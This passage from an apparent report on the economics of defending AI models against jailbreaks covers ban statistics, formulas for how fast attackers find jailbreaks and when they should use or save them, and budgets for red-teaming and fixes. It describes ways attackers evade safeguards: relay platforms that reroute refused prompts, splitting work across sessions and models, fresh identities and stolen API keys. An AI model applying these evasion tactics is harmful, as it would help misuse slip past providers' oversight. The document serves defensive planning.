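The number of accounts can also differ from the number of people. A small group of Russian freelancers who were building a drone swarm had nine accounts and used eight of them only for ordinary work. The study also doesn't report how many users needed a jailbreak, and some may have got what they wanted with requests that looked innocent.

Total bans are an even worse guide to the number of attackers. Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025). Its next half-yearly figure was 690,000 (Anthropic, 2025), and its figure for the first half of 2026 was 11.4 million (Anthropic, 2026). The number of attackers is unlikely to have fallen by a third and then risen sixteenfold. One reason for the increase may be that the later totals cover more offences. By the second half of 2025, Anthropic's listed grounds for a ban included breaches of its terms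 of service and its rules on supported countries, as well as misuse. Some bans are also mistakes. Users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and the company overturned 42,000 bans.

For biological weapons, the numbers are much smaller. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reports that Anthropic identified about 35 distinct research efforts with potentially concerning activity over 30 days. The company couldn't tell whether the people involved intended harm. Those in the five cases it described in detail were working scientists, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Possibly none of the 35 efforts involved anyone trying to make a weapon, and Anthropic may have missed others that did.

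### How quickly someone finds the first jailbreak

Suppose that finding a universal jailbreak takes 1,000 skilled hours on average. Ten attackers who each spend ten hours a week put in 100 hours a week between them, so the first discovery takes about ten weeks. A thousand attackers put in 10,000 hours a week and need about 17 hours. (The 1,000 hours are invented, and breaking GPT-5.5 took far fewer.)

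The average wait in weeks is H/(N·w), where H is the number of hours a discovery takes on average, N is the number of attackers and w is the hours each spends per week. The formula assumes that every hour of searching has the same small chance of success, so the actual wait can be much shorter or longer than the average. If ten attackers have an average wait of ten weeks, there is still about a 10% chance (1 − e^(−0.1)) that one of them succeeds in the first week.

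Safeguards can become less effective after release because many more people can look for ways around them, as Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. This is a problem for testing before launch, since a thousand outsiders each working ten hours a week would need only days to match the thousands of hours that testers spent on Fable 5.

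But most outsiders aren't as good as professional testers, and hardly anyone in Anthropic's public challenge got past all the questions. Suppose that ten of the thousand attackers are experts who each need 1,000 hours per discovery, and the other 990 each need 100,000. The experts together average 0.1 discoveries a week and the others 0.099, so the first discovery takes about five weeks instead of 17 hours. In this example, the 990 amateurs add about as much as ten more experts would. A provider should therefore care more about the number of experts than the total number of attackers, although the number of experts is harder to estimate.

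Attackers also copy each other. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which compares how much it costs to jailbreak different models, discounts near-duplicates, since ten successful jailbreaks that are minor variations on one technique reveal only one distinct weakness. Attackers who try the same ideas can be discounted in the same way. If a thousand equally skilled attackers read the same forums and effectively form fifty groups, with everyone in a group trying the same ideas, they make the progress of fifty people and need two weeks. But attackers who share partial results may also save each other time, and it isn't clear which effect is larger.

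Once someone posts a working jailbreak publicly, the 990 amateurs no longer have to find one themselves and can do what only the experts could do before. Clymer and colleagues note that the person who shares a jailbreak may not want to misuse it. They simulated a universal jailbreak suddenly making a model's safeguards useless while novices were working on a large-scale attack. In the simulation, the risk took three months to pass the acceptable threshold because each attack needed a lot of time. A provider that fixed the problem or restricted access within one month would have acted soon enough.

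That result depends on example figures and on the simulation's assumption that the jailbreak wouldn't change how many people attempted an attack. A famous jailbreak might well attract more attackers. The three-month figure also doesn't apply to hacking. One ShinyHunters affiliate took roughly three hours to go from a stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems. Anthropic estimates that adjusting a classifier takes at least one day, which would be too slow to prevent that.

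When someone posts a jailbreak publicly, the provider at least learns about it, so an attacker who keeps a jailbreak secret can use it for longer.

### Using a jailbreak now or saving it

An attacker with a secret jailbreak has to decide when to use it. Using it gives the provider a chance to notice and block it. If the attacker waits, the jailbreak may stop working anyway, but waiting may also let the attacker use it on a much more capable model.

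A July 2026 essay, *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, describes this choice with a simple model. Let Δ be the number of months the attacker waits. The jailbreak has a half-life of h months, so the chance that it still works is 2^(−Δ/h). AI capabilities double every τ months, and the author assumes that each doubling adds the same amount of value. A jailbreak that would bring in $100 today would bring in $200 after one doubling and $300 after two. The expected value of waiting, compared with using the jailbreak today, is

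U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) · (1 + Δ/τ)

At first, the value may grow faster than the risk of losing the jailbreak. After Δ months, it is growing at a rate of 1/(τ + Δ) per month, which gets smaller over time, while the chance that the jailbreak still works shrinks at a constant rate of ln 2/h. The attacker should stop waiting when the two rates are equal, which gives

Δ* = h/ln 2 − τ

If this is negative, the attacker should use the jailbreak immediately. The essay sets τ to 4.3 months, the doubling time that the research organisation METR measured for the length of tasks AI systems can complete.

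| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best delay | Chance it still works then | Expected value compared with using it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | about 0 | almost 100% | 1.0 times |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.2 times |
| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 1.9 times |

If jailbreaks have a half-life of six months, an attacker who waits accepts a 40% chance of ending up with nothing in return for an average gain of about 20%. Many people would turn that down. The case for waiting is strong only if jailbreaks last about a year.

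If some attackers wait, the attacks a provider sees are weaker than the ones it could face. According to the essay, many skilled hackers may also not have bothered with jailbreaks yet because current models are too weak to be useful to them. Both groups would probably start attacking when a much stronger model came out, so a provider that has seen few attacks in recent months can't assume the same will be true of its next launch.

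Fixing jailbreaks faster gives attackers less reason to wait. An attacker benefits from saving a jailbreak for stronger models only if its half-life is longer than τ·ln 2, or about three months. If it is shorter, the attacker does better to use the jailbreak at once, on today's weaker models, where the provider has a chance to catch them. But a provider can't directly fix a jailbreak it has never seen, so quick fixes to reported jailbreaks shorten the life of a hidden one only if someone else finds and reports it, or if the fix for another jailbreak also blocks it.

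General improvements to the safeguards may matter more. The bounty firm 0DIN found that far fewer of its known jailbreaks worked on Fable 5, which had broader classifiers, than on earlier Claude models, though the suspension cut that test short. An attacker who had saved one of these jailbreaks for Fable 5 would probably have found that it didn't work.

The model's results depend heavily on the assumption that value grows in a straight line. If the value of a jailbreak doubled every time capabilities doubled, an attacker with a half-life longer than 4.3 months would do best to wait forever, which is absurd. A better model may add very little for an attacker who only wants phishing emails, so that attacker has no reason to wait. For someone whose project is beyond any current model, a jailbreak is worth almost nothing today but could be worth a great deal after one more release. In addition,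 METR's figure measures the length of tasks, which may not track criminal profits closely.

The model also assumes that attackers plan ahead. Its author thinks it "reasonably likely" that some very well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks, as others stockpile software exploits, but gives no example of a group doing so. Software flaws are also better suited to stockpiling. Ablon and Bogart, whom the essay cites, estimated that half of them last about five years or more before anyone discovers and discloses them. Jailbreaks probably don't last nearly as long, because providers often replace their models and classifiers.

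Evidence from actual attackers is mixed on whether they save their jailbreaks for later. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos models up to August 2026. Attackers may have been saving their jailbreaks, but the safeguards may also have worked, or Anthropic may have missed the attacks. Some attackers clearly value stronger models highly. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in four days in a failed attempt to reach an unreleased Claude model. Yet several espionage groups were already using Claude's weaker models for everything from phishing to developing exploits, so they weren't waiting for something better. They could still have kept their best techniques in reserve.

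Patience probably varies with the type of attacker. Suppose a criminal has a 50% chance of being in prison or out of business within six months, and holds a jailbreak with a half-life of six months. The chance that both the criminal and the jailbreak are still active halves every three months, so the best delay falls to about zero. A publicity seeker has even less reason to wait, because someone else could post the same jailbreak first. The model fits intelligence agencies best, since they can expect to be around in ten years. But even they can use a jailbreak rarely, on a few valuable targets, rather than either using it freely or not using it at all.

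### Switching to another model

An attacker who can't get past one provider's safeguards may try a different model. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. The request came through an intermediary platform that gave people access to Claude from places where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Singh (2026) reports in *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* that when Claude rejected a prompt, the platform sent it to other models with more permissive safeguards, so users didn't have to switch models themselves.

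Attackers can also download an open-weight model (one that its developer has published) and run it on their own computers, where no provider can monitor or ban them. One Chinese defence researcher used Claude to write software for suppressing air defences and connected that software to a model they ran on an internal network.

These alternatives reduce how much capability an attacker gains from a jailbreak. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) measures this gain as the extra share of harmful tasks that an attacker can complete by using a strong model with safeguards instead of a weaker one that will answer anything. Suppose a freely available model can complete 50 out of 100 tasks. Blocking a jailbreak of a provider's model then prevents 5 tasks if the jailbroken model can complete 55, and 40 if it can complete 90.

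Now suppose that a competitor's model can also complete 90 tasks and takes an afternoon to jailbreak. The first provider's safeguards then do little more than delay attackers by an afternoon. They still protect the provider from bad publicity, and its staff may see fewer attacks and conclude that the safeguards are working. But the public's safety depends on the easiest model to jailbreak among those capable enough for the attack, and tests have found large differences between providers. One provider's effort does the most good when its model is much more capable than its competitors', or when their safeguards are about as strong as its own.

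*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) argues that real attackers have limited computing budgets and choose attacks by their return on investment. If so, a slightly better safeguard mostly drives away people who have a good alternative, which prevents little harm. The attackers who would gain most from a particular model are the most willing to keep trying.

Attackers can also split a job between models, using a strong model for the parts that look harmless and a weaker one for the rest. They can also move between one provider's models. Anthropic's classifiers kept a researcher who was planning bird flu experiments from using its most capable models, so the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with weaker Claude models over several weeks. A provider that protects only its newest model will miss some of this activity.

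### How monitoring and bans deter attackers

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) found that, for small open-weight models, an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once keeps rising with repeated attempts, though not according to a simple power law. Patient attackers would therefore eventually get through many safeguards if they could keep trying freely, but monitoring and bans make this harder.

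Suppose each attempt takes ten minutes, the provider bans an account after twenty attempts on average, and setting up a new account takes three hours. The bans add nine minutes to each attempt, so a search that would have taken 1,000 hours takes 1,900. If identity checks raise the setup time to thirty hours, each attempt effectively takes 100 minutes and the search takes 10,000 hours. Ten attackers each working ten hours a week would then need about two years, compared with ten weeks if there were no bans, even though the classifiers are no better.

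Clymer and colleagues suggest a way to measure this effect. The provider tells its red-teamers when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to the time they have spent. It doesn't ban them, since that would waste their time. A separate team works out how long the penalty should be by trying to get around the identity checks.

The provider can then estimate how many attackers would give up. In their model, the expected yearly harm is

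a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempted attacks per year and D is the damage from a successful one. The function p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t on the attack, and f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend. Safeguards reduce p(t) by making the same work take longer. For example, an attacker who is willing to spend 60 days on a project that takes 40 with an unprotected model will probably finish it. If getting around the safeguards adds another 30 days, the attacker will probably run out of patience first. The estimate is only as good as the provider's guess about attackers' patience, and Clymer and colleagues call their own model a toy with highly uncertain parameters.

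Bans also change how attackers behave. A group in Yemen that used Claude to develop software for guided weapons split its work across many sessions so that no single session showed what the group was doing. Others get new accounts. According to Singh, the operator behind the chikungunya request returned with new identities after Anthropic banned the accounts involved and worked with partners to take down the relay networks.

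Stolen API keys are a bigger problem because they make a new account nearly free. Criminals collect keys that companies have accidentally exposed in apps and public code, and sell them through brokers. In the example above, an attacker with enough stolen keys would again need ten minutes per attempt, and the provider would ban the customers whose keys were stolen.

Providers can also take a long time to notice that someone is breaking the rules. Between 5% and 7% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or up to $2.33 billion, may have come from people who resold access without permission or used Claude in unsupported countries. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti based this estimate on the company's share-offering documents, according to Sostav's *Anthropic могла заработать до $2,3 млрд на нарушителях правил доступа к Claude* (2026). Most of these customers presumably had no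 interest in weapons or hacking. But Anthropic says that finding and blocking them takes time, and it continues to receive their payments until they are blocked.

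## Setting the budget for finding and fixing

Once a provider has roughly estimated what it could lose and how hard attackers are trying, it can work out how much to spend searching for jailbreaks. The usual rule in economics is to keep spending until the next dollar prevents only a dollar of expected loss. Expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability, so a 20% chance of losing $100 million is an expected loss of $20 million.

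### The marginal rule and the 37% ceiling

*Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) applies this rule to an imaginary maker of household appliances. A break-in to one of its databases would cost the firm $100 million, and has a 20% chance of happening without further protection. The first million dollars spent on security halves the expected loss, from $20 million to $10 million. The second million saves another $3.3 million, the third $1.7 million and the fourth exactly $1 million. A fifth would save only $0.7 million, less than it costs, so the firm should stop at four, even though spending all five million would cut the expected loss by almost $17 million.

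Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, built the model behind this example. A firm faces a possible loss L, which already takes into account how likely an attack is. An attack succeeds with probability v if the firm spends nothing more on security, and with probability S(z, v) if it spends z. The firm's net gain from spending z is

[v − S(z, v)] · L − z

and it is largest when one more dollar lowers S · L by exactly one dollar. Gordon and Loeb worked out where this happens for two broad families of functions,

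S = v/(αz + 1)^β and S = v^(αz + 1)

where α and β describe how much security a dollar buys. In both families, the best budget is always below 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss v · L. It is often much smaller. If β = 1, as it does for the appliance maker's database, the limit is 25%.

Some assumptions behind this ceiling fit jailbreaks badly. The model assumes the firm already has basic security, so even a little extra spending helps. A provider with no classifiers first has to build some, and that fixed cost can push its spending above the 37% ceiling. The model also assumes a constant threat, although attackers who fail against one AI model may move to another.

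The ceiling also depends on the shape of S. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson found functions that meet all of Gordon and Loeb's conditions but have a best budget of almost 50% of the expected loss. Relaxing one technical condition raised that to nearly 100%. These functions describe threats that a firm can remove almost completely for a finite sum. Suppose $9 million would remove an expected loss of $10 million, with each dollar preventing about $1.11 of it. The firm should then spend the whole $9 million, or 90% of the expected loss. Jailbreaks don't seem to work like this, since no provider has removed them all and the first weeks of searching probably turn up the easiest ones. For ordinary losses, 37% is a reasonable guide, though it doesn't always hold.

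Gordon and Loeb excluded catastrophic losses because they assumed a risk-neutral firm, which cares only about the average outcome, and they thought that assumption unrealistic for immense losses. A firm that dislikes risk should spend more. So a provider might use the 37% figure for fraud or embarrassment, but not for a jailbreak that could help someone start a pandemic. The percentage also applies only to losses that the firm bears. If a provider bears a tenth of the harm, the most it should spend is 3.7% of the total. *Investing in Cybersecurity* describes a later version of the model that adds outsiders' losses to the firm's own to find the best budget for society.

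In practice, the hardest part is estimating S. Gordon and Loeb concede that there is no simple way to work out how likely an attack is or how likely it is to succeed. A provider would need to know how much another month of searching lowers the chance of a harmful jailbreak, and it has no source for that figure.

### A race between attackers and defenders

A simple race can give a rough idea. This is an illustration with invented numbers. A new AI model has K kinds of jailbreak, and someone will eventually find each of them. Attackers spend A hours searching and the provider's own staff spend D hours. An hour is equally productive for both sides, so attackers find any given jailbreak first with probability A/(D + A). If they do, the provider loses L. If the staff get there first, they fix the jailbreak and it does no harm. An hour of staff time costs c. The provider wants to minimise

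K · L · A/(D + A) + c · D

One more hour of searching lowers the first term by K · L · A/(D + A)². The provider should stop when this equals c, which gives

D* = √(K · L · A/c) − A

or zero if the result is negative. Mathematically, this is Gordon and Loeb's first family with β = 1, so the provider never spends more than 25% of K · L.

Suppose there are 20 kinds of jailbreak, each would cost the provider $500,000, and an hour of searching costs $200. A provider that never searches loses $10 million.

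| Attackers' hours | Provider's best hours | Cost of searching | Chance that attackers find a given jailbreak first | Searching plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4,500 | $0.9 million | 10% | $1.9 million |
| 12,500 | 12,500 | $2.5 million | 50% | $7.5 million |
| 40,000 | about 4,700 | $0.9 million | 89% | $9.9 million |
| 50,000 | 0 | $0 | 100% | $10 million |

The best amount of effort rises with the number of attackers and then falls. Against 500 hours of attack, the provider's first hour prevents about $20,000 of expected loss, but its staff soon get so far ahead of the attackers that extra hours hardly matter. Against 12,500 hours, staff need to search for much longer to keep up, and the first hour still prevents about $800. Against 40,000 hours, the first hour prevents only $250, barely more than it costs, because attackers will find almost every jailbreak first. Against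 50,000 hours, the first hour prevents only as much loss as it costs.

A provider facing 50,000 hours of attack can still slow attackers down. This may be worth far more than searching, which is all the race includes. If bans and identity checks cut the attackers' effective search time from 40,000 hours to 4,000, the provider's total cost falls from $9.9 million to $4.9 million, not counting the price of the checks. Searching also becomes more worthwhile, and the best number of hours for the provider to spend on it rises from about 4,700 to about 10,100.

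Because of the square root, the provider doesn't need very precise estimates. If L is four times as large and attackers still spend 500 hours, the best search takes 9,500 hours, about twice as long as before. But the race is a crude model. There may be jailbreaks that nobody ever finds, which makes searching less valuable than the formula implies. Fixes can also fail, and staff may catch an attacker's jailbreak before it has done its full damage.

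A provider has much less reason to search for jailbreaks if outsiders bear most of the harm. If it bears only 10% of each loss, it counts a $500,000 jailbreak as $50,000. When attackers spend 500 hours searching, the provider's best search effort then falls from 4,500 hours to about 1,080. It saves about $680,000 on searching, but attackers find 32% of the jailbreaks first instead of 10%, and the total harm rises by about $2.2 million. The provider also stops searching altogether when attackers spend 5,000 hours, instead of 50,000.

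### When more attackers also cause more harm

The fall in effort at the bottom of the table depends on the assumption that a jailbreak does the same damage however many people are attacking. That assumption is doubtful because once someone posts a working jailbreak, every other attacker can use it.

Suppose instead that the loss from each jailbreak grows in proportion to the attackers' hours, so that L = ℓ · A, where ℓ is the loss per attacker hour. The best search becomes

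D* = A · (√(K · ℓ/c) − 1)

If this is positive, it always rises with A. Setting ℓ to $1,000 gives the same $500,000 loss as before when attackers spend 500 hours. The square root is then 10, so the provider should search for nine hours for every hour that attackers spend. Against 500 hours, that is 4,500, as in the table. Against 50,000 hours, it is 450,000 hours at a cost of $90 million, whereas the original race recommended no searching at all. (The jailbreaks would then threaten $1 billion of losses, so $90 million is only 9% of what is at stake.)

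Real losses probably fall between these two cases. A public jailbreak that helps with phishing does more damage as more people use it, but a spy who keeps a jailbreak secret does the same damage however many other attackers are searching. If the loss grows more slowly than the number of attackers, the provider's best level of effort does eventually fall, but perhaps only at a level of attack that no provider will ever face. If L grew with the square root of A, for example, the provider would give up at 5 million attacker hours. So a provider that wants to search less because it has too many attackers needs evidence that the extra attackers wouldn't cause extra harm.

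### Whether finding flaws pays at all

The race assumes that if the provider doesn't find a jailbreak, an attacker will. In 2004, Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, questioned a similar assumption about ordinary software. When a well-meaning researcher reports a flaw and the maker releases a patch, attackers learn about the flaw too, and many computers stay unpatched for months. Call the cost of the attacks that follow C_pub. If the researcher keeps quiet, the flaw does harm only if an attacker rediscovers it, which happens with probability p. The attacker then uses it secretly for a while, at a cost of C_priv, before it becomes public. Reporting the flaw therefore reduces the expected damage only if

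p · (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If the secret attacks cost a fifth as much as the public ones, p has to be above 83%.

To estimate p, Rescorla used a public database of software flaws. If researchers were using up the supply of flaws in a program, they should have found fewer as it got older. Among flaws introduced from 1997 to 2000, only those from 1999 showed a clear decline. Even on the reading most favourable to flaw-hunting, researchers took between two and a half and three and a half years to find half of all flaws. Rescorla found little evidence that reporting flaws was worthwhile, even if finding them cost nothing.

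Ozment and Schechter's *Milk or Wine* (2006) reached a more hopeful result with better data. It used the source code of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers prioritize security, to date each flaw. People reported 58 flaws in the original code during the first half of the seven-and-a-half-year study and 28 during the second. A statistical model suggested that about two-thirds of the original flaws had been reported by the end. Progress was slow, though, with the median flaw lasting at least 2.6 years. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, later extended the data to 2020, added the Firefox browser, and found that both programs became less vulnerable with time.

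Ozment and Schechter couldn't measure how hard people were looking for flaws, so some of the decline may reflect fading interest. In *Software Security Economics*, Neuhaus and Plattner (2012) found that at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, the number of people committing security fixes changed in proportion to the number of fixes. A fall in fixes could therefore mean that fewer people are working on them rather than that fewer flaws remain.

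Rediscovery is even harder to estimate because attackers who find a flaw rarely announce it. Ablon and Bogart's finding that half of unpublished software flaws last about five years or more suggests that rediscovery is slow, though others may have found some of those flaws in secret. In 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found long-lived bugs in OpenBSD, among other programs. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, 2026) point out that the age of such a bug shows only that nobody had patched it, and that others may have known about it for years. Estimates of p that rely on public reports are therefore probably too low. When someone on a mailing list objected in 2004 that different people tend to find the same bugs, Rescorla replied that the question was open and needed more study.

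Rescorla's argument is much weaker for jailbreaks, because a provider can change the safeguards on its own servers without telling anyone. Customers don't have to install a patch, so C_pub is close to zero unless somebody publishes the technique. The search is then worthwhile if it prevents more harm than it costs. If finding and fixing a jailbreak costs $25,000, and an attacker who found it would cause a loss of $500,000, the search pays if there is more than a 5% chance that an attacker would otherwise find it. The threshold is somewhat higher once the provider counts the harmless requests that a fix may block.

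Rediscovery is probably also more common for jailbreaks than for software flaws, because attackers write jailbreaks in ordinary language and copy each other's ideas. There seems to be no good public estimate of the rate, but a provider can measure something similar by having two teams search separately. If the second team finds 6 of the first team's 20 jailbreaks, the rediscovery rate is 30%. An outside attacker with different habits might find fewer of the 20, and many attackers together might find more.

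It is less clear whether providers can use up the supply of jailbreaks. OpenBSD improved partly because it changed so little. In the last version that Ozment and Schechter studied, 61% of the code was unchanged since the first. AI providers often replace their models within months, and a new model may bring new weaknesses. But a retrained classifier can also block related attacks, and the provider can reuse the classifier's training data for the next model. 0DIN's old jailbreaks worked less and less well on successive Claude models, which suggests that at least some of this work lasts.

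### Waiting to see what attackers use

Even if finding jailbreaks is worthwhile, a provider could leave some of the searching to attackers. Böhme and Moore, who study the economics of security, argue that a defender may do better to wait and fix whatever attackers actually use. The defender often doesn't know which of its many weak points attackers will choose, and money spent on the others is wasted.

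Suppose a provider has 20 weak points that would each cost $50,000 to find and fix, and attackers will use three of them this year. Fixing all 20 in advance costs $1 million. If the provider waits and each attack does $100,000 of damage before the provider stops it, the damage and fixes cost $450,000 in total. Waiting is cheaper as long as each attack does less than about $283,000 of damage.

Waiting for a flaw to be exploited before fixing it suits jailbreaks better than many software flaws, because a provider can see its own traffic and, as Peng and colleagues showed, retrain a classifier from very few examples. For a jailbreak that makes a chatbot swear, waiting is clearly the right policy, since the first few users will do almost no harm.

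If one of the three attacks could cost $100 million, however, waiting is a terrible policy, because the provider could lose that much before learning where to spend $50,000. In the worst cases, there may be no second attack to prepare for. Waiting also fails if the provider never notices the first attack, and attackers with the most valuable jailbreaks have good reason to use them quietly.

Some catastrophic projects, such as building a biological weapon, are slow enough that a provider can search less for jailbreaks in advance and still block one in time if it spots it in the first week. Hacking leaves much less time to react. Even for slow projects, the provider needs good monitoring and staff ready to act on it, so it moves money from searching to monitoring rather than simply saving it.

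### Dividing the budget between finding and fixing

A jailbreak that a provider has found but not fixed still works. Suppose one team confirms 12 jailbreaks a month and another can fix 8. After a year, the provider has fixed 96 and has 48 waiting. If it hires more searchers and confirms 16 a month, it still fixes 96 but now has 96 waiting. The extra searching helps only if it finds jailbreaks that are more dangerous than those already waiting, so that the provider can fix them first. It also produces a longer list of working jailbreaks that someone could steal.

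Fixers need some spare capacity even if they can keep up on average, because reports tend to arrive in bursts, such as after a launch. In the simplest queue model, with random arrivals and repair times, the average time from report to fix is 1/(μ − λ) months, where μ is the average number of jailbreaks staff can fix in a month and λ is the average number reported. If staff can fix 10 a month and 8 are reported, the average time is about two weeks. If 9.5 are reported, it is two months. A manager who moves idle fixers to searching could therefore make fixes take much longer.

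The right split between finding and fixing jailbreaks depends on what each costs. If a jailbreak costs $20,000 to find and $5,000 to fix, a provider with $1 million can find and fix 40, and should spend 80% of the money on finding. If AI tools cut the cost of finding one to $2,000 and the provider still spent 80% on finding, it would find 400 but fix only 40. If it spent 71% on fixing instead, it could find and fix about 140.

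Pesoli and colleagues argue that something like this is already happening in ordinary software. They use "bugonomics" to mean the economics of producing, proving, prioritising and fixing security flaws. In one campaign, Anthropic ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times for under $20,000 and got several dozen findings. If "several dozen" means between 24 and 48, each finding cost at most about $400 to $800 to produce. Anthropic also said the run that found one OpenBSD flaw cost under $50, but Pesoli and colleagues give this figure little weight because nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

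Somebody then has to check the findings. When Claude Opus 4.6 searched the Firefox code for two weeks in early 2026, Anthropic submitted 112 reports, of which 22 were genuine vulnerabilities, so Mozilla's staff had about five reports to review for each real vulnerability. Mozilla rated 14 of the 22 as highly severe. Pesoli and colleagues calculate that if each report took between half an hour and two hours to check, at $100 to $250 an hour, checking would have cost between $5,600 and $56,000. The time and wages are guesses, but the calculation shows that checking can easily cost as much as searching.

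A few weeks later, Mozilla reported 271 bugs that Mythos had found in a single version of Firefox. In April 2026 Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources. So a large organisation can handle far more reports if it prepares for them. Mozilla had built a system that also removed duplicates, tracked the bugs, tested the patches and fitted them into its release schedule. Volunteers who maintain open-source software usually can't do this. Pesoli and colleagues suggest judging such efforts by accepted fixes per hour of maintainers' time rather than the number of reports.

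The same measure would suit jailbreaks, though the bottleneck is different. Retraining a classifier is quick, but staff still have to reproduce each reported jailbreak and check that the fix doesn't block too many harmless requests. AI tools can help with all of this, but a person probably needs to make the final decision about which customers to inconvenience. A provider that buys an automated jailbreak finder should expect to hire more people to handle the jailbreaks it finds.

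### How defence has to grow with attack

Attackers can use automated tools too. If the tools help both sides equally, the provider's best budget in the race stays the same. Suppose they make everyone ten times as productive. Attackers who spend 500 hours now do the equivalent of 5,000 hours of searching without the tools, and the provider pays $20 instead of $200 for the equivalent of one such hour. The provider's best budget is still $900,000, and attackers still find 10% of the jailbreaks first. If only the attackers speed up, the provider's best budget rises to about $2.2 million, and even at that budget attackers find 32% of the jailbreaks first.

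It therefore matters which side gains more from extra computing power. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, most of whom worked at FAR.AI, the non-profit that Gleave runs, studied this in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024). They used language models that were small even then, with up to about 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and turned them into classifiers for tasks such as detecting spam. They attacked each classifier automatically, added the attacks to its training data, retrained it and repeated. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attacks' success rate from above 90% to below 20%.

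For the spam filter, they also measured how much computing attackers needed in order to keep succeeding 2% of the time. At every model size, doubling the computing spent on this training forced attackers to spend more, but less than twice as much. Suppose the attackers' cost rises with the defender's computing to the power s. If attackers double their computing, the defender has to multiply its own by 2^(1/s) to hold them to the same success rate. If s were 0.8, that would be a factor of 2.4, and if s were 0.5, it would be a factor of four. (These values of s are invented.)

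Howe and colleagues also found that making a model larger didn't reliably make it harder to attack, but larger models gained more from the training. They suggest that if this trend continued, attacking would eventually take more compute than defending. Larger models also coped better with attacks that differed slightly from those in training. None coped reliably with attacks that differed a lot, and a provider can't count on attackers to use familiar methods.

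Deployed models may be easier to defend than the study suggests. The strongest attack in the study used the classifier's internal workings, which customers of a closed model can't see. The attackers also didn't face monitoring or bans. And a provider only has to do the training once, while these attackers had to repeat their work for each new input. This last advantage disappears if attackers find a universal jailbreak, because they can reuse it.

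More recent results are mixed. Patient attackers kept making progress against the small open models that Biroli tested. Howe and colleagues cite 2025 work by Zaremba and others suggesting that letting a model compute for longer before it answers can reliably make it more robust. Providers pay for that extra computation on every request, but they pay for a round of training only once.

Better designs can also matter more than bigger budgets. Anthropic's two-stage classifiers, for example, resisted testers well and needed far less computing than the first generation. No one could have predicted this from a curve drawn for the older design, so providers should be careful about extrapolating any of these trends far. A provider can draw its own curve by running the same automated attack with more and more computing after each round of retraining. If attackers' costs are rising more slowly than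 its own, the provider has good reason to spend its next dollar on redesigning its safeguards or slowing attackers down.

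## Choosing who searches for jailbreaks and how they are paid

A provider can look for jailbreaks by paying its own staff, hiring outside experts, offering prizes to strangers, running automated attacks, or letting a government institute test the model. The table shows what each option usually contributes. It rests partly on judgement, since there seems to be no published test of them all on the same model.

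| Who searches | Tends to find | Tends to miss | Main cost | When the fixers hear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal red team | Weaknesses that take inside knowledge | Ideas that the designers also missed | Salaries | The same day |
| Contracted experts | Attacks that take weeks of skilled work | Anything outside the contract | Fees | Within days, if the contract asks for early reports |
| Government institutes | Strong new techniques | Models and topics they have no time for | Access and staff time | Often before launch, sometimes too late for a redesign |
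| Automated search | Many variations on known attacks | Approaches unlike the ones it starts from | Computing | Within hours |
| Open competitions | Surprising ideas from strangers | Attacks that take longer than the contest | Prizes and grading | During the contest or soon after |
| Bug bounties | Jailbreaks that turn up after launch | Anything the rules exclude | Rewards and checking | After staff have checked the report |

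### What each kind of searcher contributes

Employees can see how a classifier scored an attempt, adjust it and try again a minute later. They can also find faults that have little to do with machine learning, such as bugs in the software around the classifiers. In the January 2026 paper on *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic reported that such bugs could create effective jailbreaks, however good the classifiers were. But people who design a safeguard tend to test it against the attacks they designed it to stop. The paper credits two employees with red-teaming the classifiers, so outsiders probably did most of the searching.

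Specialist firms bring techniques they have learned on other companies' models. At least three such organisations, Haize Labs, Gray Swan and FAR.AI, have tested Anthropic's classifiers. Government institutes have the same advantage, and the UK AI Security Institute may be the strongest attacker that providers allow to test their models. CNAS reports that the institute developed a jailbreak for Fable 5 within hours, as it had for GPT-5.5. However, a provider can't set an institute's priorities, and the institute's findings may reach officials who can take the model off the market.

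Automated search is the easiest method to repeat. In 2025 Anthropic tested its classifiers on 10,000 generated prompts, which included many of the best attacks then known, and a provider can rerun a test like that after every change. Anthropic later advised continuing to use human red-teamers as well, because relying on synthetic tests alone can lead to overfitting the safeguards to a limited set of cases.

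Competitions and bounties reach people a provider would never have thought to hire, but somebody has to check the reports they send in. The open-source project curl ended its bounty in January 2026 after a flood of unreliable reports, some of them written with AI, according to Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*. Jailbreaks can be easier to check than software flaws if the provider sets the questions in advance, because a program can then grade most of the answers.

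### Anthropic's tests of its classifiers

Anthropic has published more about paying outsiders to find jailbreaks than any other provider discussed here. In its first bounty, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours over two months attacking a prototype classifier. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single technique that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, but nobody found one. However, the prototype also refused too many harmless requests to be practical, and blocking so much made it easier to defend.

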